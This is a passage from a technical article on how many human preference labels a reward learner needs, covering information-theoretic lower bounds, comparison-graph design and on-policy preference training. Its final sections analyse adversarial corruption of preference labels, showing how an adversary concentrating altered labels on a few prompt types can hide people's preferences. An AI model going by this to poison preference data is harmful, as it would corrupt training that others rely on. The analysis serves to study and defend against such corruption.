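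For the 100 unrelated types, the full set of 2¹⁰⁰ worlds is a poor packing, because neighbouring worlds differ on only one type. But a random string of 100 binary digits differs from a given string in 25 places or fewer with probability at most exp(−12.5), so we can keep adding strings until we have more than 268,000, every two of which differ in at least 26 places. This is a version of the Gilbert-Varshamov bound from coding theory. A learner that is wrong on 12 types or fewer identifies the string, so by Fano's inequality it needs at least 348 labels.

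We can also do without a packing. Scarlett and Cevher give a version that replaces M with the number of worlds divided by the largest number that a single set of answers fits well. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives a more general form, which depends on the probability that an answer chosen without any labels has a small loss. For the 100 types, counting nearby worlds in this way roughly triples the requirement.

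| Argument for 100 unrelated types | Labels required for an average error of 5% |
|---|---|
| Best pair of worlds | 23 |
| Fano with a packing | 348 |
| Fano, counting nearby worlds | 1,026 |
| Assouad | 1,985 |
| Exact two-world form of Fano on each type | 2,457 |

The two highest figures come from splitting the problem by type, so Assouad's lemma is the better tool when the questions are separate and their losses add up. It also needs only the divergence between neighbouring worlds.

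Fano's inequality is better when the learner has to find out which features matter. Scarlett and Cevher give an example with numerical measurements instead of labels, where only k out of p coefficients are nonzero. Their lower bound on the number of measurements grows as k · log(p/k). With ten relevant features among 10,000, the logarithm is 6.9, and this factor arises because the learner must find the ten. But Fano's inequality is often awkward to apply when the learner chooses its questions as it goes, because each choice depends on earlier labels, which makes the information in the next label hard to calculate.

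### Scores for d items and linear rewards

Shah and colleagues apply Fano's inequality to d items that each have their own score. Their Theorem 1 measures the error on the comparisons that people actually made. For each of the n comparisons, take the estimated reward difference minus the true one and square it. The average of these squares is

error = (1/n) · Σ [ (ŵ_a − ŵ_b) − (w_a − w_b) ]²,

where w is a true score, ŵ an estimate, and a and b the items compared. For every estimator there are scores on which the expected error is at least a constant times d/n, and maximum likelihood achieves a constant times d/n. The typical error in a reward difference is the square root of this, √(d/n), which is why lost reward usually scales as √(d/n).

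The theorem requires that the learner know the link function and that the function's logarithm be strongly concave over the range of possible reward differences, as it is in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. The cap B on the scores still applies. The pairs must be fixed in advance and must link all the items, directly or through other items. The lower bound also requires a minimum number of labels, which depends on B and on the pairs.

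The d/n term comes from the packing used in the proof. The packing has about exp(0.3d) members, so log M grows in proportion to d. The divergence between two members is at most a constant times n times the squared distance between them. Shah and colleagues scale the packing so that this divergence never exceeds 0.01d, which makes the squared distance proportional to d/n. For large d, the labels then provide only about a thirtieth of the information the learner needs.

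The upper and lower bounds match only up to constants, which are far apart. The lower bound contains a numerical factor of at most about 0.00005, divided by a quantity ζ that depends on the link function and the cap. The upper bound increases with ζ. For the Bradley-Terry model, ζ is 2.4 when the cap is 1, but about 5,500 when the cap is 5. We can therefore use the theorem to see how the error changes with n and d, but not to predict the error for a particular dataset.

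Richer answers from people do not change this rate. Shah and colleagues find the same dependence on n and d when people give numerical scores or pick the best of a fixed number of options.

Linear rewards replace the d scores with weights on d features. The number of prompts then no longer matters, because a label on one prompt also provides information about every other prompt that shares its features. The 100 unrelated types are a linear class with 100 features, each active on only one type, and the case where length alone determines the preference is a linear class with one feature. If the comparisons cover all ten features, a million prompts described by ten features are no harder, in terms of dimension, than ten items with separate scores.

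### Yes-or-no rules and the VC dimension

A system that only has to pick the better of two answers needs only the sign of the reward difference. The hypothesis class is then a set of yes-or-no rules. Its VC dimension, V, is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce all 2^V patterns of yes and no. The 100 unrelated types have V = 100, and the single shared parameter has V = 1. With linear rewards, each rule divides the d-dimensional space of feature differences into two half-spaces. The boundary must pass through the origin, so V = d. Without that restriction, V would be d + 1.

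*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) gives rates for the excess error, which measures additional disagreement with the labels rather than the fraction of wrong answers. If every label has a margin of exactly g, a wrong answer adds 2g to the probability of disagreement, so a learner that is wrong on 5% of inputs at g = 0.1 has an excess error of 1%.

When the margin can be arbitrarily small, the best achievable excess error is of order √(V/n). When every input has a margin of at least g, the lower bound becomes the smaller of

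√(V/n) and V/(2gn),

up to constants, and a learner that simply minimises disagreements with the recorded labels achieves this up to a logarithm. The margin therefore makes a difference only when it exceeds about ½ · √(V/n). With V = 100, a million labels and g = 0.1, it reduces the order of the excess error from 0.01 to 0.0005. Without a minimum margin, the hardest instances have margins just small enough that the labels can't settle the questions, but still large enough that mistakes are costly.

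The rate V/(2gn) is consistent with the exponential bound for the 100 types, because that bound assumed equally common types, whereas Massart and Nédélec allow any frequencies. Suppose that 99 of the types are rare, with a frequency of 1/(n · KL) each. Each rare type then gets about 12 labels on average, and the learner is wrong on it at least 9% of the time. Across all the rare types, these errors add up to at least a fraction 112/n of all prompts. An error of 5% then requires about 2,250 labels, not much more than before. An error of 1% requires about 11,200, compared with about 3,970 when the types are equally common.

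One class can be harder to learn than another with the same VC dimension. For half-spaces in two or more dimensions, Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound with an additional factor of 1 + log(4g²n/d), which is about 7 when d = 100, g = 0.1 and there are a million labels. Unrelated types do not need this factor. The half-space bound also contains a factor of 1 − 2g, which they could not remove, so the bound is zero when the labels are noiseless.

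The logarithm arises because the learner has to locate exceptions. There are arbitrarily large sets of inputs from which half-spaces can pick out any d/2 members. In the simplest class of this kind, the usual answer is better on all but one of N types. With only a few labels per type, some ordinary types will look like the exception by chance. This happens more often as N grows, so the number of labels needed per type grows with log N. The rate under the Tsybakov noise condition in the previous section has no such logarithm, so it can't hold unchanged for these classes at τ = 1, where every input has a fixed margin.

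### Dropping the link function

The rates for rewards assume that the learner knows the link function. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) replaces this assumption with strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on the win probabilities alone. It requires that the items have some true order, and that if item i ranks above item j, then i beats any third item at least as often as j does.

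This allows preferences that no link function can produce. In an example with four cars, people prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8. Under any link function, the reward difference between cars 1 and 2 must then be larger than that between cars 3 and 4, so the difference between 1 and 3 must be larger than that between 2 and 4. But people prefer 1 to 3 with probability 7/8 and 2 to 4 every time, which would require the opposite. This can easily happen if buyers always choose the more economical car when the difference in fuel use is large, and otherwise go mostly by comfort.

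Shah and colleagues estimate the win probability of every pair among d items from one comparison per pair, and measure the average squared error over all pairs. The best achievable error lies between a constant times 1/d and a constant times log²(d)/d, compared with order 1/d when the link function is known. The number of labels n is about d²/2, so 1/d matches the familiar rate d/n up to a factor of two. When people compare only a random fraction of the pairs, the best achievable error is still of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

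The rate stays close to d/n, even though 1,000 items have 499,500 win probabilities, because each probability limits its neighbours once the items are in the right order. The learner also has to find that order, but the logarithm of the number of possible orders, d!, is only about d · log d. The lower bound comes from the roughly d pairs of items that are next to each other in the true order, because their win probabilities can still vary freely between 0.5 and 1. The learner sees each pair once, so it makes a substantial error on about d of the d² entries in the matrix of win probabilities.

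This advantage disappears under weaker conditions such as weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the higher-ranked item wins at least half the time. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is then almost as large as with no assumption. The probabilities no longer constrain one another enough, so the learner has to estimate each pair's probability almost separately.

The flexible model is also harder to fit. The estimator with the log²(d)/d guarantee looks for the best fit over all d! orders, and in 2015 Shah and colleagues suspected that no algorithm could compute it in time polynomial in d. They left open whether some other fast method could reach the same rate. A fast alternative splits the table of results into simple patterns and keeps only the strong ones. Its worst-case error is of order 1/√d, and they prove that this method cannot achieve a better rate.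 Ignoring constants, log²(d)/d is smaller than 1/√d only above about 5,500 items, so for smaller problems the guarantees give little reason to prefer the slow method.

Dropping the link function has another drawback, which these error rates don't include. A win probability of 0.73 no longer corresponds to any particular reward difference, so the learner can estimate how often people prefer one answer, but not how much reward it loses by giving the other.

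### Which features raise the bound

The number of parameters in a hypothesis class is a poor guide to how many labels a learner needs. A reward that multiplies length by the sum of two weights has two parameters, but only their sum affects the labels, so the learner has just one number to estimate. When strong transitivity holds, the 499,500 win probabilities among 1,000 items are about as hard to estimate as 1,000 scores. The lower bound grows with the number of unknowns that affect the loss and that labels on other inputs don't help to estimate. It grows by a further logarithmic factor if the learner must also find where the exceptions are.

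Small margins raise the lower bound for choosing the better answer, but a large margin helps less when the goal is to estimate probabilities. Shah and colleagues study transitive models in which every pair has at least a fixed margin, and the lower bound on estimation error is still of order 1/d. A learner can know which item usually wins and still need many labels to find out whether it wins 70% or 90% of the time.

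The lower bound for a narrow class is smaller only because the theorems assume that the truth lies in that class. Some sets of win probabilities allowed by the transitive models are so far from every link-function model that fitting one always leaves an average squared error above a positive constant. When Shah and colleagues simulated such a case, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stopped falling as they added items and comparisons, while the error of the pattern-based method kept falling. If the truth lies outside a class of yes-or-no rules, Massart and Nédélec's guarantee includes an extra term equal to twice the excess error of the best rule in the class.

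This produces an error floor in the example with 100 types. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer on 90 types and the longer one on the other ten. A learner that allows only one shared preference will soon settle on shorter answers and be wrong on 10% of the types, however many labels it gets. Taking a separate majority vote for each type reduces error much more slowly at first, but the average error falls below 5% after about 6,700 labels and keeps falling.

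## What was compared, and what was not

The bound of 1,985 labels for the 100 prompt types is for labels spread evenly over the types, which is the best case. Real datasets contain many comparisons of some answers and few or none of others. The choice of comparisons can change the best achievable error by a large factor, even with the same hypothesis class, number of labels and label quality.

### The comparison graph

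Draw a point for each of d items and a line between two items if somebody compared them. Give each line a weight equal to the share of the n comparisons that went to that pair. Shah and colleagues describe this comparison graph by a matrix called the Laplacian, L. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the vector with 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Then

L = (1/n) · Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and vᵀLv = Σ over pairs (share of comparisons) · (v_a − v_b)².

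If v is the error in the estimated scores, vᵀLv is the average squared error over the comparisons people made. The best achievable value of this average, given in the previous section, is d/n for every connected graph. But an estimate can fit the compared pairs well and still be far off on the individual scores.

The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, λ₂, indicates how far off the estimated scores can be. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their differences unchanged. λ₂ is the smallest value of vᵀLv over all v whose entries sum to zero and whose squared entries sum to one. When λ₂ is small, a large error in the scores can barely change the differences between compared pairs.

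If the graph has two separate pieces, λ₂ is 0. Raising every score in one piece by the same amount then changes no label probability, so no amount of data can rank items from different pieces against each other, as Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. This error floor exists even if every labeler is honest and careful.

Labellers for a language model usually compare only answers to the same prompt. If every answer had its own score, the comparison graph would have at least one separate piece per prompt. This is harmless when the model only has to choose among answers to one prompt, unless it gives an answer that nobody compared with anything, which would be disconnected even from other answers to the same prompt.

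### The same labels on different pairs

Theorem 2 of Shah and colleagues concerns the total squared error over the d scores. Apart from constants that depend on the link function and the cap on the scores, and once n is large enough, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least

max(d², 1/λ₂) / n,

and maximum likelihood achieves d/(λ₂n). The eigenvalues of L always add up to 2, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(d − 1). When it is of that order, both bounds are of order d²/n, or d/n per score.

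Three designs achieve this. In a complete graph, people compare all pairs equally often. In a star, they compare every other item with one central item. In an expander, they compare each item with only a few others, but the graph has no bottleneck.

The error is much larger for a path, where people compare only neighbours in a fixed sequence, and for a barbell, where they compare all pairs within each half of the items but only one pair across the halves. In both, λ₂ is of order 1/d³, so the error is between d³/n and d⁴/n. For 100 items, ignoring constants, the lower bound for the path is 100 times that for the complete graph, so learning from the path takes on the order of 100 times as many labels.

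Shah and colleagues prove a more precise result for a related problem, in which people report each reward difference as a number with normally distributed error. The best achievable error in that problem is proportional to (1/n) · Σ 1/λ, summed over the nonzero eigenvalues, and they conjecture the same for preference labels. When items are nearly tied and there are many labels, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry gives an error of (4/n) · Σ 1/λ. The table applies that formula to 100 items and a typical error of 0.1 per score.

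| Design | Pairs compared | Order of the worst-case error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,950 | d²/n | 19,600 |
| Star | 99 | d²/n | 38,800 |
| Barbell | 2,451 | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 274,000 |
| Path | 99 | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 660,000 |

With constants included, the path needs 34 times as many labels as the complete graph. On the path, the estimated difference between the two end items is a sum of 99 estimates, and their errors accumulate. The star uses the same number of pairs as the path, but any two of its items are at most two steps apart.

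The barbell needs so many labels because its linking pair gets only one label in 2,451. Giving that pair about 6% of the labels would reduce the number required from 274,000 to about 32,000. A dataset with one weak link therefore needs more labels on that link rather than a new design.

Shah and colleagues simulated these designs under the Thurstone model, averaging 40 trials for each point. They generated the true scores in six ways, four of which imitate the worst cases for particular graphs in their proof. Errors were smallest for the complete and star graphs and largest for the barbell and path graphs. For the complete and star graphs, errors followed d²/n even on the scores meant to be hardest for them.

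They also ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers earned 20 cents for a set of questions about the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between American cities. Each experiment had 140 workers, assigned at random to a path, barbell, grid, expander or complete graph, and each estimate used the answers of five randomly chosen workers. The complete graph did best and the path worst. These results support the ranking of the designs, but not the exponents of d. All three tasks also have correct answers, unlike questions of taste.

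### From scores to a choice of answers

A learner that has to pick one answer doesn't need every score to be accurate, but a single badly overestimated score can make it pick a bad one. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which maximum likelihood fails this way.

One prompt has four answers, and two features affect an answer's reward. The first lowers it by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | Features | Reward | Comparisons |
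|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | −0.9 | n − 1, all with answer 2 |
| 2 | first only | −1 | n − 1 with answer 1, one with answer 3 |
| 3 | neither | 0 | one, with answer 2 |
| 4 | second only | 0.1 | none |

Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates the weight of that feature accurately. It learns about the first feature only from the single comparison of answers 2 and 3, and the worse answer wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When this happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a large positive weight. The greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, then chooses answer 1 and incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss tends to 0.27 as n grows, which is above the 0.1 in the theorem.

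Pessimistic maximum likelihood greatly lowers the estimate for answer 1, because that answer's reward depends on the barely tested first feature. The reward of answer 4 is just the weight of the second feature, which the comparisons of answers 1 and 2 measure well even though nobody compared answer 4. The pessimistic learner therefore picks answer 4, or perhaps answer 3 while n is small. With linear rewards, coverage depends on which features people compared, not on which answers.

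The loss of 0.1 in the first section is a failure of plain maximum likelihood, not a minimax bound, because the pessimistic learner's loss on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n. The data in the example also become more lopsided as n grows, because answers 2 and 3 are still compared only once. If that pair received a fixed share of the labels, plain maximum likelihood would also choose correctly once n was large enough.

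The minimax bound of Zhu and colleagues, Λ√(d/n) up to a constant, comes from a different set of instances, to which they apply Assouad's lemma. There are d/3 prompts with three answers each. On each prompt, answer 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than answer 2, and the learner must find out which. People compare each of these two answers with answer 3, but only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons include answer 1. The other labels have the same distribution either way, so they don't help. At Λ = 10, only 2% of the labels help, compared with half at Λ = 2, so every learner, including a pessimistic one, needs 25 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

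### Why near-certain preferences carry little information

The number of comparisons on a line of the graph is not all that matters. Under Bradley-Terry, the variance of a reward difference estimated from m labels is about 1/(m · p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better answer wins. The quantity p(1 − p) is the Fisher information in one label. For a reward difference Δ it equals

1 / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))²,

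which is the weight that Bong and Rinaldo give to each line of the comparison graph, on top of its share of the comparisons.

| Reward difference | Better answer wins | Information relative to a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.027 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00018 |

A single label nearly always shows which of two very different answers is better, but it gives hardly any information about how much better. The learner needs the size of that difference to infer the result of a comparison that nobody made.

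Suppose there are two good ways to remove the carpet stain, with rewards of 6 and 5, and people compared each of them only with a useless answer of reward 0. The useless answer wins about once in 400 comparisons against the better method and about once in 150 against the other. The learner can only tell the two methods apart by counting these rare wins, and it needs about 2,800 labels to do so with 95% confidence. If people had compared the two methods with each other, 11 labels would have been enough.

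The two-point argument makes this a lower bound. If the two good answers are about R better than the useless one, the divergence between a label's distributions in the two worlds shrinks like e^(−R), so any learner restricted to these comparisons needs a number of labels that grows like e^R.

Comparing intermediate items can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 11 items have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and the learner wants to estimate the difference between the best and the worst. Comparing each item with the next takes about 43 times fewer labels than comparing the best and worst directly. A path of comparisons like this is a poor design for nearly tied items, but it can work well when the items' rewards are far apart and the path follows their order.

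A very strong item may also win all its comparisons, in which case maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of its score. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming a known cap on the scores, which Bong and Rinaldo consider unrealistic when there are many items. They prove instead that finite estimates exist with probability at least 1 − 2/√d if n is at least 2 · log(d)/λ₂, where λ₂ now comes from the graph weighted by information.

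For 100 equally good items, their condition requires about 1,800 labels on a complete graph. On a path, it requires 3.7 million, although 990 labels, ten for each neighbouring pair, are enough for the same probability of success.

Many guarantees treat every label as if it came from the least informative pair, so the number of labels they require grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For rewards between −5 and 5, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues states the factor of about 150 given earlier, but its proof allows reward differences of up to 10, which give a factor of about 22,000. This factor multiplies the error bound, so the number of labels required grows with the square of the factor, while the information in a label falls only in proportion to the factor. Part of the exponential growth in this guarantee therefore comes from the analysis.

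*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows that exponential growth is not necessary for learners that choose their own comparisons. According to the paper, all earlier guarantees for this family of algorithms contained an exponential factor, and other researchers had conjectured that it might be unavoidable. The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, has a guarantee without that factor. This agrees with the stain example, where the exponential factor disappears once somebody compares the two good answers directly.

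### When people name only the winner

Some systems show people several answers and record only the favourite. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) measures how much this loses compared with recording a full ranking. The learner shows the same k items every time. A person's impression of each item is its reward plus random noise with variance at most V. The noise must follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution or the one that yields the Bradley-Terry model. The learner must recover the order of all the items, but may swap two whose rewards differ by less than a tolerance t.

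For a probability of failure δ, the worst-case lower bounds are, up to constants,

full rankings: (V/t²) · log(1/δ),

winners only: (V/(P_min · t²)) · log(1/δ),

where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. The paper also gives algorithms that match both bounds up to logarithms and need to know only V, not the exact noise distribution.

P_min cannot exceed 1/k, and it shrinks exponentially as the rewards spread out. If five answers have rewards 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the worst answer wins 1.2% of the time under the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options. The lower bound for learning from winners only is therefore 86 times the bound for full rankings, ignoring constants. With winners only, the learner can order the two worst answers only after each has won often enough to compare their frequencies, whereas every full ranking includes a comparison of the two.

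This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' earlier result that picking the best of several options leaves the dependence on n and d unchanged. They cap the scores and keep the number of options small, so no option can be too unpopular, and the added difficulty from rare winners is included in their constants.

Whether the P_min factor matters depends on the loss. Alovisetti and colleagues contrast their bound with an earlier guarantee by Saha and Gopalan, which is of order k/t² up to logarithms and does not include P_min. The earlier guarantee uses a loss based on differences in e^reward instead of reward, so swapping two unpopular items adds almost nothing to it. That loss is probably adequate for a system that only has to give one good answer, but it would be a bad choice for learning which of two harmful answers is worse.

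The bound also depends on showing all k items every time. With only two items, naming the winner also ranks them, so a learner that could show the two weakest items alone would not have to wait for their rare wins against the full set. Alovisetti and colleagues leave the choice of subsets as an open problem.

### Answers the base model rarely gives

In preference training for language models, people usually compare answers generated by a model. The fixed base policy may rarely or never produce the answers that the trained model should give.

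The target policy is the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/penalty strength) and rescales. Suppose a prompt has two answers that differ in reward by 1, and the penalty strength is 0.1. The multiplier in favour of the better answer is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base policy gives that answer once in 22,000 attempts, the target policy gives it about half the time. A learner that samples from the base policy needs about 22,000 samples, on average, to see the better answer once.

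Two earlier papers, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), use an example of this kind. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, they show that any learner starting from the base policy, online or offline, needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage of the target policy, which grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

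The claimed bound must apply only to learners that depend on a model to produce the answers, because a learner that could submit either answer for comparison would need only a few labels to find the better one. The same paper lists both works among those whose exploration methods improve or avoid the dependence on coverage.

These results give a number of samples below which learning fails, but not how the error falls afterwards. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* provides a rate for offline learners. Let Γ be the coverage ratio, the smallest number such that the target policy's answers vary at most Γ times as much as the base policy's in every feature direction. The hard instances have one prompt with d possible answers, each with its own parameter. The target policies are nearly uniform, while the base policy gives some answers very rarely. For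 every estimator that uses n labelled pairs from the base policy, the worst-case error is at least

KL(target ‖ learned policy) ≥ constant × min(Γ/n, 1/d²).

The number of labels needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to Γ, which in this construction grows exponentially with the permitted distance between the base and target parameters. The 1/d² limit arises because all the candidate targets are nearly uniform, so even a guess can't be far from the truth. If the answers come from another model, that model's coverage replaces Γ.

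### What new comparisons can avoid

An online learner can use its early labels to decide what people should compare next. On-policy DPO is the simplest version. The current model produces pairs of answers, an annotator labels them, the model trains on the labels with the usual DPO loss, and the cycle repeats. Once the model has learned a little about the target, it gives good answers more often, and the next batch of comparisons is more informative.

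For a parameter error of at most a, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares the total number of labels, up to constants:

offline from the base policy: Γ/a², on-policy: Γ · log(1/a).

With Γ = 10,000 and a = 0.01, this is 100 million labels against about 46,000.

The logarithm in the on-policy formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors. The two-point bound also applies to online learners, because a label on two nearly tied answers provides little evidence regardless of who chose the pair. Any learner therefore needs on the order of 1/a² labels to reach an error of a. With Γ = 10,000 and a = 0.001, the on-policy formula gives 69,000 labels, but any learner needs at least about a million, constants aside. The offline learner would need ten billion. Collecting new comparisons can thus remove only the factor Γ that multiplies 1/a² in the offline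 case.

On-policy DPO also can't learn about an answer until its model produces it, so learning can still start late if the best answer is very rare. Exploration methods add an incentive to try answers that the labels provide little information about. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie and colleagues tested one such method, XPO, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It did better on chat benchmarks than the same procedure without the exploration term, and about as well as a model trained on four times as much data. They call this evaluation preliminary.

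A well-chosen fixed set of comparisons can also help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a method that selects pairs before training to cover all feature directions, then combines them with on-policy data. It converges in two rounds, and its guarantee doesn't depend on Γ. The offline lower bound therefore applies to data drawn from a poorly matched model, and a dataset collected in advance can avoid it if its pairs are well chosen.

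Online learning needs an annotator between rounds, which is slow and expensive if the annotators are people. Many systems use an AI judge instead, and repeated training on the same judge's labels can make a model overfit to them. The on-policy guarantee assumes the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly.

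## A corrupted share of the data and the error that remains

Random flips slow learning, but enough labels still bring the error toward zero. This is no longer true when an adversary can alter a fixed share of the labels, because the number of altered labels grows with the dataset.

### Chance or choice

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Huber's model of random corruption to preference labels. Each label independently has probability ε of coming from a bad source, which may favour either answer to any degree. Mandal and colleagues and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* use a stronger model, in which an adversary chooses which records to alter.

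If 10,000 labels are spread evenly over 100 prompt types and ε = 5%, then about five of each type's 100 labels are bad under the model of Zhou and colleagues. An adversary with 500 alterations could instead alter every label on five types.

The even spread in the first case depends on corruption changing only the labels, not the prompts. Huber's original model replaces whole records, including the prompts, so a bad source could put all of its records on one topic.

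### The floor on a single pair

Go back to the two carpet answers. In world 1 labels favour a with probability 1/2 + ε, and in world 2 with probability 1/2 − ε. In world 1 the adversary changes a share ε of all the labels from a to b, and in world 2 it changes the same share from b to a:

world 1: (1/2 + ε) − ε = 1/2,

world 2: (1/2 − ε) + ε = 1/2.

The learner sees an even split in both worlds. With ε = 5%, a true win rate of 55% looks exactly like one of 45%. The KL divergence per label is zero, so the total over n labels is zero too, however large n is. Any learner is then wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Under Bradley-Terry, a 55% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20, so every learner loses at least 0.10 on average in one of them. In general,

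lost reward ≥ ½ · log((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ≥ 2ε.

To make its alterations look like ordinary randomness, the adversary has to choose among the labels at random, so the number it needs to alter may exceed its limit of εn. Hiding a slightly smaller margin makes this unlikely. With 10,000 labels, an adversary can hide a margin of 54.5% to 45.5% and exceed its limit of 500 less than 1% of the time. More data helps the adversary slightly, since with a million labels it can hide 54.9% to 45.1%.

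A majority vote comes within a factor of two of this lower bound. If the true margin is above ε, the alterations can't overturn the majority once there are enough labels, so the vote can be wrong only where the reward difference is at most 0.20. At 100 labels, the sampling error in the win rate is five percentage points, and beyond that the corruption matters more than the shortage of labels.

Random flips at the same 5% rate would only turn 55% into 54.5%, and about a quarter more labels would make up for it. Huber's model falls between random flips and an adversary. A bad source that always favours b will replace some labels that already favoured b, and those replacements have no effect. Such a source can hide a preference of at most 52.6% to 47.4%, about half the margin that an adversary can hide.

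### Putting all the flips in one place

An adversary who leaves most prompts alone can do far more damage on the rest. If it spends its whole budget on a share p of the comparisons, it can hide a margin of ε/p there, up to the maximum of 1/2. With ε = 5%:

| Where the altered labels go | Share altered there | True win rates that look alike |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 5% | 55% and 45% |
| Half of the prompts | 10% | 60% and 40% |
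| A fifth | 25% | 75% and 25% |
| A tenth | 50% | 100% and 0% |

In the last row people are unanimous, and the learner still can't find out what they prefer.

For the 100 unrelated prompt types with a margin of 0.1, any learner needs at least about 2,000 labels to reach an average error of 5% with no corruption. If 5% of the labels are corrupted, no number of labels is enough. Hiding the preference on one type takes a tenth of that type's labels, which is 0.1% of the dataset, so the adversary can hide the preferences on 50 types. The learner has to guess on those and gets half of them wrong, for an average error of 25%. A plain majority vote does worse, because slightly more alterations per type reverse the vote, and the adversary can do this on 49 types. The lower bound on the error falls to 5% only if the corrupted share is at most 1%.

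If a single parameter, such as a preference for short answers, decides all 100 types, the adversary would have to alter 10% of the whole dataset to hide it. It can't do that by altering only 5%, so a learner with enough labels gets every type right.

The average error doesn't keep growing with the number of parameters. With just two parameters, each covering 50 types, a 5% corruption budget is enough to hide one of them completely, and the error floor is 25%, the same as with a hundred parameters. The number of parameters does affect how much corruption can damage a particular type. If tax law makes up 1% of the labels and has its own parameter, altering 0.5% of the dataset is enough to hide a unanimous preference about tax law, but if tax law shares its parameter with everything else, the same alterations barely move the estimate. A narrow hypothesis class therefore protects against concentrated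 corruption, but it has its own error floor if preferences about tax law differ from the rest.

### The dε bound

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound of this kind for learning from numerical rewards. Their learner has a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, and must find a good policy for tasks that last H steps. The rewards are linear in d features, and an adversary may replace a share ε of the record. However the data were collected, no learner can guarantee, with probability above one quarter, that its policy comes within a constant times

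d · H · ε

of the best one.

The proof uses d actions with unrelated rewards. The least-recorded action has at most 1/d of the records, so an adversary who can alter a share ε of all records can raise that action's average recorded reward by dε. Suppose another action is truly better by dε/2. After the alterations, the least-recorded action looks better by dε/2, and the learner can't tell whether it is better or the adversary inflated its rewards. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses dε/2 per step in one of these two cases.

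This adversary needs to know only how often each action appears in the dataset, and it changes only the rewards. It does damage because it can concentrate those changes instead of spreading them evenly.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a classic result in robust statistics, where the error in estimating a d-dimensional average from corrupted data need not grow with d. Each record in that setting provides information about the whole average, whereas here the learner estimates d separate averages and each record is about only one. Once d reaches 1/ε (20 when ε = 5%), the bound rules out any useful guarantee.

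Most of the argument carries over to preference labels. Suppose people compare d answers to one prompt, in any design. Each comparison involves two answers, so some answer appears in at most 2/d of the comparisons. Let the other answers be tied, and let this one be either better or worse than the rest. By altering only its comparisons, the adversary can hide a margin of dε/2, and under Bradley-Terry every learner has

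lost reward ≥ ½ · log((1 + dε)/(1 − dε)) ≥ dε

in one of the two worlds, as long as dε is below 1. Two answers give the 0.10 from before. With ten answers and the same 5%, the floor is 0.55. With twenty, the adversary can hide everything about one answer, and only the cap on rewards limits the loss. The factor H drops out because giving an answer is a single step. For linear rewards the bound is a worst case, since unrelated answers are the hardest kind of linear class, and features that many answers share make the adversary's job harder.

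A second theorem of Zhang and colleagues concerns learners that aren't given ε. In one version of their example, one action appears in 5% of the records and earned a reward of 1 every time, while another action makes up the rest and earned 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first action may really always earn 1, or it may always earn 0 and an adversary altered every record of it. A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must choose the first action, so it loses 1/2 per step if the data are corrupted. A learner given that ε is 5% can discount an action with so few records. The same problem arises in preference learning, since the rewards could be wins and losses against a fixed rival answer. When the data cover all directions well, the method of Zhang and colleagues works without being given ε.

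### What the learner can still guarantee

If the adversary can alter only labels, ordinary maximum likelihood with capped weights already offers some protection, because the influence of a single label is limited. Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, with length at most 1. Reversing that label changes the gradient of the average loss by xᵢ/n, so εn reversals move it by at most ε. How far the fitted weights move depends on how sharply the loss curves. Let s be the smallest slope of the link function over the permitted reward differences, and let ξ measure coverage in the least-covered feature direction. The curvature is then at least sξ, and the weights move by at most

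ε/(sξ).

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* proves this rate, up to a constant and a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. For the 100 unrelated types, ξ is 0.01, and at ε = 0.1% the formula gives 0.42. An adversary that puts all its flips on one type can hide a reward difference of 0.41, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

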